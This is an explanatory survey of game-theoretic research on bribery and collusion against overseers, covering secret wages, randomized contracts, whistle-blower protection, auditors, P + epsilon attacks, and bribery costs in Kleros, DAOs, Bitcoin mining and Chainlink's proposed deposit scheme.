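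Overseers' wages also have to stay secret. If overseers could show agents their pay slips, the well-paid ones would do so to demand a larger bribe, and agents would conclude that the rest would accept less. Without proof, agents have little reason to believe an overseer who claims to be well paid, since a badly paid one would say the same. This is another reason to vary the checks instead of the wages, since an overseer is unlikely to have a document that shows how closely the principal is watching.

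### Making every bribe a bad bargain

Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020), in *Sweet Lemons*, prove that if the principal can also adjust the agent's pay, secrecy can remove all the harm from collusion. The principal can then achieve whatever they could if the overseer's information were public, even when only the overseer and the agent have it and can collude. On average, the overseer is paid only what they could earn elsewhere.

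In one example, a principal must choose between options 0 and 1 and wants the choice to match the facts. The overseer and the agent both know the facts, and the agent gains 10 if the principal chooses wrongly. An ordinary contract cannot prevent a joint lie. To do so, the pair's total pay for reporting 0 would have to be at least 10 higher than for reporting 1 when the facts are 0, and at least 10 lower when the facts are 1. No fixed pay scale can satisfy both conditions.

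The solution uses two pay scales. The principal picks one at random, tells only the overseer which it is, and asks both parties for a report. If the reports differ, both parties pay a heavy penalty, so neither can lie alone without being penalized. If both report 0, one scale pays the overseer 5.5 and charges the agent 11. If both report 1, it charges the overseer 5.5 and pays the agent 11. The other scale reverses these payments. Each party's payments average zero.

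Suppose the facts are 0 and the agent wants both to report 1. Compared with the truth, the lie has these effects:

| Report that pays the overseer | Overseer's gain from the lie | Agent's gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the lie) | +11 | −12 |
| 0 (the truth) | −11 | +32 |

The agent would gain from a deal in the second case, where the lie brings it 32 and costs the overseer only 11. But no price works, because the agent cannot tell the cases apart. A bribe above 11 attracts both kinds of overseer, and the lie is then worth 10 on average (halfway between −12 and 32), which is less than the bribe. A bribe below 11 attracts only overseers who want to lie anyway, and the agent loses 12. Even if such an overseer offered to pay the agent for the lie, they could offer at most 11, which would not cover that loss.

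The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where the sellers most eager to accept a price may be the ones with bad cars. The equivalent here is an overseer who accepts a bribe because they already benefit from the false report.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich's result holds even when the overseer knows everything about the agent, the case in which Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found overseers useless. In both models, the principal needs the conspirators to be uncertain about each other. That uncertainty already exists in Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, whereas the principal creates it in von Negenborn and Pollrich's.

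The result assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk, and that the overseer has no stake in the outcome and no way to prove which pay scale applies. It also assumes that the pair settle their side payments before the official ones arrive, because a bribe that depended on the official payments would undo the secrecy. Honest reporting is only one equilibrium, and the proof does not rule out others in which the two collude.

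If the overseer dislikes risk or cannot pay fines, the scheme still works, and the principal can bring its expected cost as close to zero as it likes, but only with ever larger penalties for the agent. If neither the agent nor the overseer can pay much, von Negenborn and Pollrich doubt that the general result holds, although it might in particular cases.

### A broker who arranges the deal

Two people who cannot agree on a bribe might ask a third person to arrange it. In *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker*, Clausen and Stapenhurst (2023) imagine a developer who wants planning permission worth 1 million koruna and an inspector who has found endangered species on the site. The governor can prevent a bribe by paying the inspector slightly more than 1 million for the evidence. Clausen and Stapenhurst ask whether there is a cheaper way.

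In the first scheme, the governor secretly gives the developer and the inspector each a random number between 0 and 1. If the inspector reports the evidence, the governor refuses permission and compares the numbers. If one number is at least twice the other, the person with the larger number wins a prize of just over 1 million. Each wins a quarter of the time, so the scheme costs about 500,000 on average, half as much as the simple reward.

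Suppose someone proposes a bribe of 500,000, which would split the value of the permission equally. The inspector will accept only if her number is low enough that she expects to win less than half the time. Her chance of winning depends on which developers would accept, so this condition can hold only if the highest number at which she accepts is lower than the highest at which the developer accepts. By the same reasoning, his highest number must be lower than hers. Both cannot be true, so one of them always refuses. Clausen and Stapenhurst show that bribes of other sizes fail in the same way.

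A broker can get around this. Both parties privately show the broker their numbers. If neither would win a prize, the broker tells the inspector to hide the evidence and charges the developer 1 million for the permission. Otherwise the broker tells the inspector to report it. Neither party loses by taking part, and the broker earns 1 million half the time.

To stop the broker, the governor draws a third random number and keeps it secret. This number replaces the fixed factor of two in determining how far ahead a player must be to win. The broker can still see both players' numbers but no longer knows whether either would win. Clausen and Stapenhurst prove that no broker can now make a profit, that the average cost is still about 500,000, and that no cheaper scheme of this type deters bribery.

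This seems to contradict von Negenborn and Pollrich, who reduce the cost to zero while also allowing a third party to arrange the deal. The results differ because their principal can impose fines, whereas Clausen and Stapenhurst's governor only awards prizes. Half of the prize money also goes to the developer, who receives 250,000 on average for a site that should never have qualified. The governor can change the game to favour the inspector, but by Clausen and Stapenhurst's formula, cutting the developer's average prize to 62,500 raises the total cost to 625,000.

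### Threats and retaliation

High pay gives an overseer a reason to refuse a bribe but does not protect them from threats. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent who threatens to punish an overseer for reporting corruption. The agent does not see the report, only whether the principal acts against the agent.

If the principal acts on every accusation and never acts otherwise, any action reveals that the overseer has accused the agent. The agent can therefore threaten to retaliate severely against the overseer if the principal acts. The overseer then keeps quiet, the principal does nothing, and the agent never has to carry out the threat. The policy would work perfectly if the overseer didn't fear retaliation, but under this threat it gives the principal no information.

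Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose sometimes acting even when the overseer has reported nothing wrong, so that an overseer who has made an accusation can plausibly deny it. To keep its threat of retaliation effective, the agent must then also punish overseers who obeyed, and retaliating leaves the agent worse off.

In one of their examples, the agent gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if the principal acts. The best policy is to act on half of all accusations and on about 5% of clean reports. If the overseer reports the agent, the agent loses 5 on average, which cancels the gain. The agent could silence the overseer only by threatening retaliation so severe that the agent itself would lose about 87 by carrying it out. The principal would still act on 5% of clean reports, and each time the agent would lose 10 from the action and 87 from retaliating. That loss also averages about 5, so corruption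 brings the agent no net gain either way.

Acting on only half of the accusations reduces the number of honest agents the principal investigates. The overseer's protection depends on the ratio between the rates at which the principal acts after accusations and after clean reports, here just under ten to one. If the principal acted on every accusation, the same protection would require action after about 10% of clean reports. Since this policy deters corruption, all of those reports would be true, and the principal would be investigating twice as many honest agents.

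In the model, a lack of complaints can mean either that there is little corruption or that overseers are afraid to report it. When eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other, 99.1% of the ratings were positive, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel attribute partly to fear of retaliation. They recommend first giving overseers enough cover that complaints start to arrive, and then raising the rates of action with and without a complaint in the same proportion. If complaints fall after that, corruption has probably fallen too.

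The same cover lets a malicious overseer accuse an honest agent and deny it just as easily. If an investigation harms even the innocent, acting more often after clean reports makes honesty less rewarding, which can increase corruption.

### Auditors from outside

Tirole concludes from his model that principals should keep overseers and agents from getting to know each other too well. Courts won't enforce secret deals, so these deals depend on trust, which takes time to build. He suggests this is one reason organizations move managers between departments and hire consultants, and academic journals hide the names of referees. He adds that creating a special police unit to watch the police does not solve the problem, since someone has to watch the unit.

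*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) adds an external auditor to Tirole's model. Internal auditors cost the shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and are assumed never to collude. Mookherjee explains that the external auditor cross-checks the internal one.

Kofman and Lawarree also find that harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe that the manager is willing to pay, and so the cost of preventing collusion. In Ortner and Chassang's model, by contrast, a harsher punishment does not raise the fixed wage and makes the secret wage scheme cheaper. The results differ because preventing collusion altogether requires matching what a guilty manager would pay, while Ortner and Chassang only need the bribe to use up the profit from the crime.

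Some auditors would refuse bribes without a reward, but the principal may not know which ones. Kofman and Lawarree point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) that a reward for refusing bribes therefore goes to both honest and corrupt auditors. If one auditor in ten is corrupt, the principal pays ten rewards to change one auditor's behaviour. The principal can instead tolerate some bribery, but this weakens the deterrent for managers.

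The assumption that external auditors do not collude failed badly in Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting plants to have an outside firm audit their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client, so the prospect of next year's contract worked as a side payment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

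The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. For the 233 plants, they assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

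In Ortner and Chassang's terms, the repeat measurements raised q, and the central fund removed the plants' easiest way to pay for a good report. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and it did not test secret wages. Two years may also be too short to see how plants would adapt. Ortner and Chassang warn that agents take time to discover which overseers will accept a bribe, so a reform can look better at first than it does later.

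## Bribes that depend on how the vote turns out

Secret wages make it hard for an agent to settle on a bribe with a single overseer. When several overseers vote, a briber can instead offer a conditional bribe, whose amount depends on how the whole panel decides. In the best-known version, the briber pays nothing if the bribe works. Andrew Miller thought of it in January 2015, and Buterin published it that month as the P + epsilon attack. P is the reward for matching the majority, and epsilon (ε) is a small amount added to it.

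### Paying only the losers

The vote is the same Schelling game as before, with a reward of P instead of $10. The briber promises P + ε to everyone who votes falsely, but only if the truthful side wins:

| One voter's choice | Most others vote truthfully | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | P | 0 |
| Vote falsely, no bribe | 0 | P |
| Vote falsely, with the promise of P + ε | P + ε | P |

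With the promise, a false vote pays more whichever answer wins. Voters who expect the truth to win can earn ε extra by lying, and voters who expect it to lose would vote falsely anyway to be on the winning side. If they all reason this way, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. Buterin points out that nobody has to believe the attack will succeed. Voters who are certain it will fail still vote falsely, because they expect to collect the bribe.

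Suppose there are 101 voters, P is 10 and the briber promises 11. The false answer needs 51 votes to win. The briber owes the most, 550, if it narrowly loses with 50 votes, so the briber must have 550 and commit it credibly. If 51 or more people vote falsely, the briber keeps all of it. Paying 11 for every false vote whatever the outcome would cost 561 for a bare majority and 1,111 if everyone accepted.

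Bribers can also do the reverse and pay only if the bribe succeeds. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) calls this effective bribing and contrasts it with guided bribing, which pays anyone who follows the briber's instructions. An effective bribe leaves the risk with the voters, who lose their ordinary reward if too few others vote as the briber wants. The P + epsilon offer moves that risk to the briber, who can accept it because the offer itself makes failure unlikely.

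### Adding a deposit

Now suppose each voter puts up a deposit of 1,000 and loses it by voting with the minority. A promise of 11 is no longer enough, since a voter who lies and loses is out 1,000. The briber has to promise 1,011:

| One voter's choice | Truth wins | Falsehood wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | +10 | −1,000 |
| Vote falsely, no bribe | −1,000 | +10 |
| Vote falsely, with the promise of 1,011 | +11 | +10 |

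The briber's commitment rises from 550 to 50,550 when there are 50 losing voters to cover. Buterin credits the idea to Paul Sztorc, who proposed a variant in which minority voters lose more when the vote is closer, and lose everything when it is nearly even. The briber's commitment is the same under that variant because a nearly even vote is already the worst case.

The deposit raises the amount of money the briber needs to have, but a successful attack still costs almost nothing. Setting aside 50,550 for a week at 5% a year costs about 49 in lost interest. Buterin thinks the deposit may still be worth having, since perhaps nobody with that much money wants to attack. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) adds that the underlying problem remains, because the program counting the votes can't distinguish a vote in which 80% are honest and 20% took a bribe from one in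 which 80% took the bribe. The penalties also work only if the system can take the deposits.

Another idea is to use each vote to decide who deserved a reward in the previous one, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later vote as well. Buterin found that this achieves no more than a deposit does. If voters discount future rewards by 1% a round, a reward of 10 every round forever is worth 1,000 now. The scheme is also fragile, because if voters expect the briber to buy one distant vote outright, they expect liars to win that vote, then the one before it, and so on back to the present.

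Bribery is more demanding when a system combines appeals with shared penalties. *Kleros and Augur*, by Lesaege and George, describes this combination in Kleros, a blockchain system that settles disputes by drawing token holders at random as jurors. Jurors who turn out to be right share the deposits of those who were wrong, and a larger jury can overturn a verdict on appeal. Suppose 101 jurors deposit 1,000 each, and all of them lie and lose on appeal. Any one of them could have earned 100,000 by being the only honest juror, because the other 100 would have forfeited their deposits. To outweigh that gain and the loss of the juror's own deposit, the briber would have to promise each juror about 101,000, or 10.2 million in total. The total grows with the square of the number of jurors. A briber can avoid this commitment by paying only in whichever round proves final, but jurors who expect another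 appeal then have little reason to accept.

### When one vote decides

The first table leaves out the case where the other 100 voters split evenly and the remaining voter decides the result. A truthful vote then makes the truth win and earns 10. A false vote makes the falsehood win and also earns 10, since the briber then owes nothing. Lying is therefore only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than telling the truth and sometimes better.

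The even split matters more once voters have something to lose from a false result. DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, describes a game with 99 players in which each loses 1 if the attack succeeds. If the other 98 split evenly, the last player ends up with 10 by voting truthfully and 9 by lying, so lying is not dominant. A commenter noticed that 50 truthful votes and 49 false ones are then a Nash equilibrium. The truthful voters don't switch because a single switch would make the attack succeed, and the liars don't switch because they are earning 11. The attack fails, and the briber pays the liars 539 in total.

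Buterin replied to DanielVarga that real voters could never keep such a precise balance, because some will be confused or irrational. He also assumes the chance of casting the deciding vote is zero, since a designer cannot prove it is above any particular level. Lying is then strictly better. The assumption is roughly right for a large panel unless the vote is close. If 100 people vote by tossing a coin, they split evenly about 8% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of voting truthfully, they split evenly about 1% of the time, and if the chance is 90%, they practically never do.

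A briber can also promise a voter extra money if their vote decides the outcome, as Dal Bó showed for ordinary committees in a paper he first wrote in 2000. In his example, a developer wants to buy a green area that three neighbours own together, and at least two of them must agree to the sale. Each neighbour would lose 100 if the sale went through. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting Yes, plus 100 if that vote turns out to be decisive.

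| One neighbour's vote | Both others vote No | The others disagree | Both others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Yes, with the offer | 0.01 | 0.01 | −99.99 |

Voting Yes is now strictly better in every column, so all three vote Yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the developer pays three cents for a decision that costs the neighbours 300. Talking beforehand does not help them, because each would still gain a penny by breaking a promise to vote No.

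### Voters who care about the truth

Buterin states his conclusion only for voters who are not mostly altruists, but what the altruists care about makes a large difference. Dal Bó distinguishes the loss a voter suffers when the panel makes a bad decision from the loss a voter suffers by voting for a bad option, whatever the panel decides. The neighbours in his example faced only the first kind of loss, so three cents was enough to bribe them.

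Now suppose each neighbour would also pay 10 to avoid voting Yes, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. The developer must cover that for every Yes vote, so the cheapest successful bribe costs about 30. If the neighbours would pay 80 to avoid it, the bribe costs about 240. A panel may therefore be cheap to corrupt even if its members badly want the right answer to win, unless they also strongly object to voting for a wrong answer themselves.

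Bitcoin gives some indirect evidence. In 2015 its miners, who add transactions to the ledger, earned 25 bitcoins for extending the winning version of the ledger and nothing for extending a losing one. Buterin noted that promising 25.01 bitcoins to miners who extended the losing version should therefore corrupt them too. Yet Bitcoin had survived, and he suggested there might be enough altruism to leave attackers unsure of success.

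A 2018 Kleros pilot provides more direct evidence. Its jurors decided whether pictures showed a "Doge", a Shiba Inu dog from a popular internet joke. To give attackers a motive, Kleros offered rewards to people who got cats accepted. Some attackers offered the jurors P + epsilon bribes and set up programs to make the payments. Lesaege and George count 163 votes for which the bribe was guaranteed if the attack failed, and only 33 of those votes went the briber's way. If half of the voting tokens had belonged to people willing to take the bribe, a result this low would occur less than once in a million trials. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* calls this "a fair amount of resistance".

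The result is less certain than the statistics suggest, because the 163 votes reflect the attitudes of a few dozen people at most. Only 49 addresses put up deposits during the part of the pilot that Lesaege and George analyze, and of the ten jurors who voted more than once on bribed cases, eight voted the same way every time. Lesaege and George acknowledge that many of these jurors were probably enthusiasts who wanted Kleros to succeed, and that later jurors might behave differently.

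### Doubts about payment

A P + epsilon bribe is owed only if the briber loses the vote. The briber has then gained nothing and has good reason not to pay. DanielVarga calls it a promise to do something "quite crazy". Voters who doubt the promise face the ordinary Schelling game, where they do best by voting with the expected majority.

The Kleros jurors had such doubts. Some bribers only wrote a promise into the picture they submitted, and few jurors voted for them. Lesaege and George think a program did not fully convince jurors either, since it might contain a bug or a trapdoor, and jurors would hardly trust an auditor hired by the attacker. Working out why the bribe was worth accepting also took effort, and several jurors said the amounts were too small to bother with. A larger offer might persuade more jurors, but it could also convince them that the attack would succeed and that they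 would never receive the bribe.

Reputation can replace a program if the briber is around long enough. Dal Bó gives the example of a big corporation that deals with one legislature after another for decades and wants to be known for keeping its promises.

The briber also has to know how each person voted. In Dal Bó's analysis, bribery is costless only if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from others. If the neighbours vote in secret and the developer learns only the decision, the developer can pay only for the decision and must spend about 200 instead of three cents. The cost is the same if each neighbour's payment can depend only on that neighbour's own vote.

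Published vote totals can partly reveal how individuals voted. *B-Privacy* (2025) studies bribes that depend on whatever a voting system publishes, and finds that the briber's best condition for payment is the one with the largest "bribe margin", which is in effect the amount by which voting as instructed raises the voter's chance of being paid. A voter who loses 5 by complying will want a bribe of more than 10 if complying raises that chance by 50 percentage points, and more than 50 if it raises the chance by only 10 points. A system that reveals less about individual votes can therefore make them more expensive to buy.

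### Voting both ways

Voters might try to take the briber's money and still report the truth as a group. In the example with 101 voters, 51 could vote truthfully and earn 10 each, while 50 vote falsely and collect 11 each. Together they would earn 1,060, compared with 1,010 if everyone voted the same way. Assigning these roles is difficult, so Buterin considers a version in which each voter chooses at random, voting truthfully with a 60% chance and falsely with a 40% chance.

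The truth would then win about 98% of the time, and each voter would earn about 10.3 on average. But Buterin objected that a voter who always lied while the others kept to the plan would earn about 11. A voter's average earnings change almost linearly with the probability of lying, so if lying slightly more often increases them, lying every time increases them most. Everyone would therefore abandon the plan, the false answer would win, and the briber would pay nothing. Buterin left open the possibility of a cleverer form of coordination that would work.

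The plan would work for superrational voters, who assume that the others will reason exactly as they do and make the same choice, and so don't consider what would happen if they alone defected. Buterin agreed with a commenter on DanielVarga's post that superrational voters would lie with a probability approaching one half. DanielVarga thinks that this reasoning works best when voters know they are copies of the same software, and that people are rarely in that position.

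### Rival bribers

An attacker's gain is often someone else's loss, so that person may offer a bribe too. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the resulting auction, in which the winner pays nothing and the loser pays up to half the voters. If 101 voters are each promised 30, the loser could owe 1,500. A bidder who is behind cannot withdraw cheaply and can only raise the offer, which makes a later defeat more expensive.

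The higher bidder may still lose, because voters earn the most by supporting the losing side. The post suggests that each voter would choose the higher bidder's side with probability H/(H + L), where H and L are the two bids. With bids of 30 and 20, this is 60%. In a panel of 101, the higher bidder would then win about 98% of the time, so this is not stable: voters would do better to support the other side and collect the 20. If the ordinary reward is 10, voters are indifferent only when the higher bidder wins about two times in three. The vote must then be nearly even, so the losing bidder pays close to the largest possible amount.

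This prospect should discourage attackers who don't know how rich their opponents are. An attacker who knows they have far more money has less to fear, and a very high bid may be their safest choice. The post adds that some people will vote honestly whatever they are offered, or will never hear of the offers, which favours the truthful side. A reader mentioned *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, an American takeover case in which both sides made shareholders offers of this kind. The reader had also found that a rival may not be necessary when voters can appeal and the winners share a fixed sum. Voters can then gain by forcing appeals in the hope that the briber runs out of money while still owing the bribe.

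### Losses that everyone shares

A crash in the price of their own tokens may not deter voters from taking a bribe, because it also hurts those who refuse. Deb and colleagues analyze this for a blockchain on which an attack needs a third of the validators. They assume the strongest form of the deterrent, in which a successful attack makes every token worthless.

In one example, 300 validators each have a deposit of $1,000 and an expected reward of $10. A briber promises each validator who joins the attack $11 if it fails and one cent if it succeeds.

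| One validator's choice | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $1,010 | $0 |
| Accept | $1,011 | $0.01 |

Accepting is better in both columns. If exactly 100 validators accept, the attack succeeds at a cost of $1, and the 300 validators together lose $300,000. The cost of corruption is therefore close to zero, however much the tokens were worth. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) finds a similar weakness in mining, where a small miner bears little of the damage from an attack.

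This table also leaves out the deciding case, which matters much more here than in the original game. If exactly 99 others have accepted, the next validator to accept gets one cent instead of $1,010. Suppose each of the others has a one-in-three chance of accepting. A validator then has a nearly 5% chance of being the deciding one, so accepting costs about $49 on average. An extra dollar does not cover that, but the briber can cover it by raising the promise for a failed attack from $11 to $125, and would still pay only a cent per validator if the attack succeeded.

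Deb and colleagues compare this shared loss with slashing, which takes deposits only from validators who provably broke the rules. Under slashing, if the attack succeeds, a validator who refused the bribe keeps their $1,000 deposit and one who accepted has only the bribe, so the bribe has to exceed $1,000. Corrupting 100 validators costs at least $100,000.

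## How the number of overseers changes the price

Adding overseers to a panel means a briber has to buy more votes, but each vote may be cheaper, because an overseer in a larger panel is less likely to decide the outcome and so gives up less by selling. Published results differ on which effect is larger. In Newman's model of Bitcoin, many small members are cheaper to corrupt than a few large ones, but in a system proposed for the oracle network Chainlink, the cost of bribery grows roughly with the square of the number of overseers.

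### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Suppose an overseer would lose 100 if the panel gave a false report, perhaps because they rely on the panel's decisions. If they expect their vote to decide the outcome half the time, they lose 50 on average by voting falsely, so they will accept any bribe above that. If they expect it to decide the outcome 8% of the time, a bribe of just over 8 is enough.

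The table shows the cost of bribing a bare majority if each overseer thinks the others are equally likely to vote truthfully or falsely. In the third column, every overseer loses 100 from a false report, while in the last column the overseers split a total loss of 300 equally.

| Overseers | Chance of being pivotal | Cost if each loses 100 | Cost if they share a loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
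| 11 | 25% | 148 | 40 |
| 101 | 8% | 406 | 12 |

The larger panel costs more to bribe if each overseer's loss stays the same, but only about four times as much for 34 times as many members. It costs less if the overseers share a fixed loss. Token holders and miners usually do, since dividing the same holdings among more people leaves each of them with less to lose.

A larger panel can be cheaper to bribe, even when each member's loss stays at 100, if nobody expects a close vote. If each overseer thinks the others will each vote falsely one time in three, bribing a majority costs 89 in a panel of three and about 1 in a panel of 101. These prices are for ordinary bribes, and conditional bribes can cost even less.

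If overseers personally objected to lying, as some of Dal Bó's voters do, there would be a minimum bribe that each would accept. If that minimum is 10, 51 false votes cost at least 510.

### Counting voting blocs

In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) study bribery in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are groups that hold money on a blockchain and vote on how to use it, usually with one vote per token. A DAO can look more decentralized than it is if many of its voters want the same things, so Austgen and colleagues sort voters into blocs that prefer the same result in every vote. They then measure decentralization by "voting-bloc entropy". In the version they use for their proofs, this is −log₂ of the largest bloc's share of the tokens, which equals 1 if that bloc holds half the tokens and 2 if it holds a quarter.

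Their external bribery theorem states that as this entropy rises, an outside briber has to corrupt more players to be sure of winning. The proof divides the number of tokens the briber needs by the size of the largest bloc. A briber who needs 50 of 100 tokens must corrupt two blocs if each holds 25 tokens, and 50 blocs if each holds one.

This calculation is exact only if the blocs are equal in size. Suppose one bloc holds 40 tokens and 60 others hold one each. A majority of 51 tokens then requires at least 12 blocs. If the same voters regroup into blocs of 34, 33 and 33, the largest bloc is smaller and the entropy is higher, but two blocs are enough for a majority.

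The theorem also concerns how many players the briber must corrupt, not what they charge. In a remark after the proof, Austgen and colleagues say that a given number of tokens is cheaper to buy from many small holders than from a few large ones, because large holders are more likely to be pivotal. They do not prove this, and their cost formula leaves out the chance of being pivotal. In that formula, changing a vote costs slightly more than twice what the voter's preferred result is worth to them. If each token gives its owner a stake of 1, 51 tokens cost about 102 whether three people hold them or 51 do. They even begin a later section by stating that bribery becomes more expensive as decentralization increases.

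*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of the work, keeps the finding that a briber must reach more tokens in a decentralized DAO but drops the remark about price. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that larger panels are cheaper to bribe.

Having to reach more people can deter a briber. Austgen and colleagues note that buying many votes in an ordinary election is hard to organize and easy to trace, and that voters can take the money and vote as they please. They built a prototype to test whether software could remove these obstacles on a blockchain. Its transaction fees were about a third of a cent per bribed voter, so having many voters may offer little protection there.

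### Why small miners are cheap to bribe

Newman models the effect that Austgen and colleagues only remark on. An attacker wants miners who control most of Bitcoin's mining power to help rewrite the ledger. If the attack succeeds, Bitcoin becomes worthless and the miners lose all their future mining income. The economist Eric Budish had put an upper limit on the cost of such an attack by assuming that the attacker compensates miners for this whole loss. Newman points out that a miner needs compensation only for the extra risk their own participation creates.

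Suppose all future mining income is worth $1 million, and ten miners have 10% of the mining power each. Each would lose $100,000 in a successful attack. If a miner's participation raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, taking part costs that miner $10,000 on average, and bribing all ten costs $100,000. Now suppose there are 100 miners with 1% each. Each would lose $10,000 and raises the chance of success by one point, so taking part costs $100, and bribing all of them costs $10,000. Under Budish's assumption, the total would be $1 million in both cases. (The attacker must also replace the income that miners give up during the attack, which is small by comparison.)

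The example follows Newman's estimate that a miner's influence on the result is roughly proportional to their share of the mining power, so each miner's expected loss is proportional to the square of that share. The estimate assumes that miners are unsure how many others will take part. If they were certain the attack would succeed without them, taking part would add no risk, and they would need almost no compensation.

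Newman also works out a more detailed version for Bitcoin at 2023 prices, in which the payments change as the attack proceeds. If the participating miners each have at most 5% of the mining power and together have 60%, the attack costs about $310 million on average. Fully compensating all miners would cost about $25 billion on the same assumptions. However, payments are highest when the result is in doubt, and in the worst case the attacker would have to pay about $60 billion. To attack at the low average cost, the attacker must therefore be able to credibly promise far more than they expect to spend.

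The miners also have to act separately. In one of Newman's examples, an attack that relies on miners with up to 20% of the power each would fail if just two miners with 15% each acted together, because together they would bear too much of the loss to accept the bribe. But a large group can be as easy to corrupt as a small miner if its manager has little at stake. A manager who keeps 1% of a mining pool's profits also bears only 1% of its losses.

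### One reporter takes all the deposits

*Chainlink 2.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design that rewards overseers for exposing a false report. Each overseer on a panel of n puts up a deposit d and reports on some fact, and the majority's answer becomes the panel's report. Each overseer also has a place in a public, randomly ordered queue.

Once the answers are public, the overseers can raise alerts in queue order. An alert sends the question to a second tier, which is slower and more expensive but supposed to be more reliable. If the second tier finds that the panel was wrong, everyone who reported falsely loses their deposit, and the first overseer in the queue who raised an alert receives all the lost deposits. An overseer who raises a false alarm loses a separate deposit.

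For an odd number of overseers, a false result takes at least (n + 1)/2 false reports, so the reward for exposing it is at least d(n + 1)/2. The briber has to offer that much to every overseer, including those who voted truthfully. Paying only the first in the queue would not work, because the next overseer could then claim the whole reward, and so on down to the last. The total is

n × d(n + 1)/2 = d(n² + n)/2.

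The table applies this formula to deposits of $20,000. For comparison, it also shows roughly what the bribe would cost if everyone who raised an alert shared the reward. Each could then expect to receive only about d.

| | 10 overseers | 100 overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Total deposits | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Reward for one reporter | $110,000 | $1.01 million |
| Cost of bribery, shared reward | $200,000 | $2 million |
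| Cost of bribery, single reward | $1.1 million | $101 million |

(Because 10 and 100 are even, a majority takes slightly more votes than the formula assumes, and the exact costs are $1.2 million and $102 million.)

Bribing ten times as many overseers costs ten times as much with a shared reward and about 92 times as much with a single reward. Each overseer who stays silent gives up the reward, so the briber has to pay the bribes if the attack succeeds, unlike in the P + epsilon attack. Breidenbach and colleagues list several kinds of conditional bribe that the design should resist, including P + epsilon, but they were still working on a formal proof.

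These amounts were calculated for a planned system. When the white paper came out in April 2021, Chainlink's overseers put up no deposits and had their reputations and future fees at stake instead. In an overview published that July, Chainlink (2021) described the deposit system as still in development and wrote that the network had never needed a second tier to settle disputes.

### What the higher price depends on

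The formula assumes that each overseer has a different owner. If ten companies secretly ran ten accounts each, the briber would have to bribe ten owners instead of 100, which would cost about $10 million instead of $101 million. If one company ran all the accounts, an alert would only move its own deposits from one account to another. Fábrega and colleagues treat accounts with the same owner as a single bloc for a similar reason. It is also unclear whether copies of one AI model should count as separate overseers.

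Separate owners can also be bribed. In *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption*, Mirzaei, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a 13-member blockchain network in which an attacker tried to get its transactions ahead of a victim's. The attacker succeeded 66% of the time when it controlled one member and paid three honest ones, compared with 58% when it controlled four members and 50% by chance. The same payments made no difference on a second network design, and the study did not estimate what the bribes would cost.

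The design also depends on the second tier being honest, which Breidenbach and colleagues assume. They suggest a committee of Chainlink's most reliable long-serving members, while Chainlink's overview proposes a vote among the businesses that use its data. An attacker could bribe either group. Suppose the second tier had 21 members who would each sell their vote for $1 million. An attacker could buy a majority of 11 votes for $11 million, and overseers in the first tier would then have no reward to give up by taking a bribe.

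Dekker, Ersoy and Erkin show in *Mitigating game theoretic vulnerabilities in Chainlink* how much the incentive to report honestly depends on a reliable second tier. If the second tier is reliable, lying pays only for an overseer who gains more from it than the other false reporters have deposited. With 51 false reporters and deposits of $20,000 each, the gain must exceed $1 million. If the second tier is completely dishonest, it punishes honest overseers, and telling the truth pays only if the ordinary fee for a report exceeds about $1 million plus the bribe. Breidenbach and colleagues intend that fee to be much smaller than the deposit. Dekker and colleagues add that second-tier members have only their expected future income to lose, and that users cannot see how much the members value that income.

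Even an honest second tier may not believe an overseer who reports a bribe. Suppose a false alarm costs the overseer $20,000. In a panel of 100, the reward is so large that raising an alert is worthwhile on average if the second tier is at least 2% likely to uphold it. In a panel of ten, the chance must be above 15%. Overseers in a larger panel can therefore remain willing to report even when the second tier often makes mistakes. But bribery becomes cheaper as the chance of being believed falls. At 50%, an overseer in the panel of 100 expects to gain about $495,000 from an alert, and buying everyone's silence costs about half as much as the formula suggests.

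### Leniency and one-sided punishment

Competition law in many countries includes a similar reward, called leniency. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid some or all of its fine, so members have a reason to report before the others do, whereas Chainlink's overseers have a fixed place in the queue. Breidenbach and colleagues' calculation also allows for something like leniency, because it counts overseers who joined in the false report among those who might expose it.

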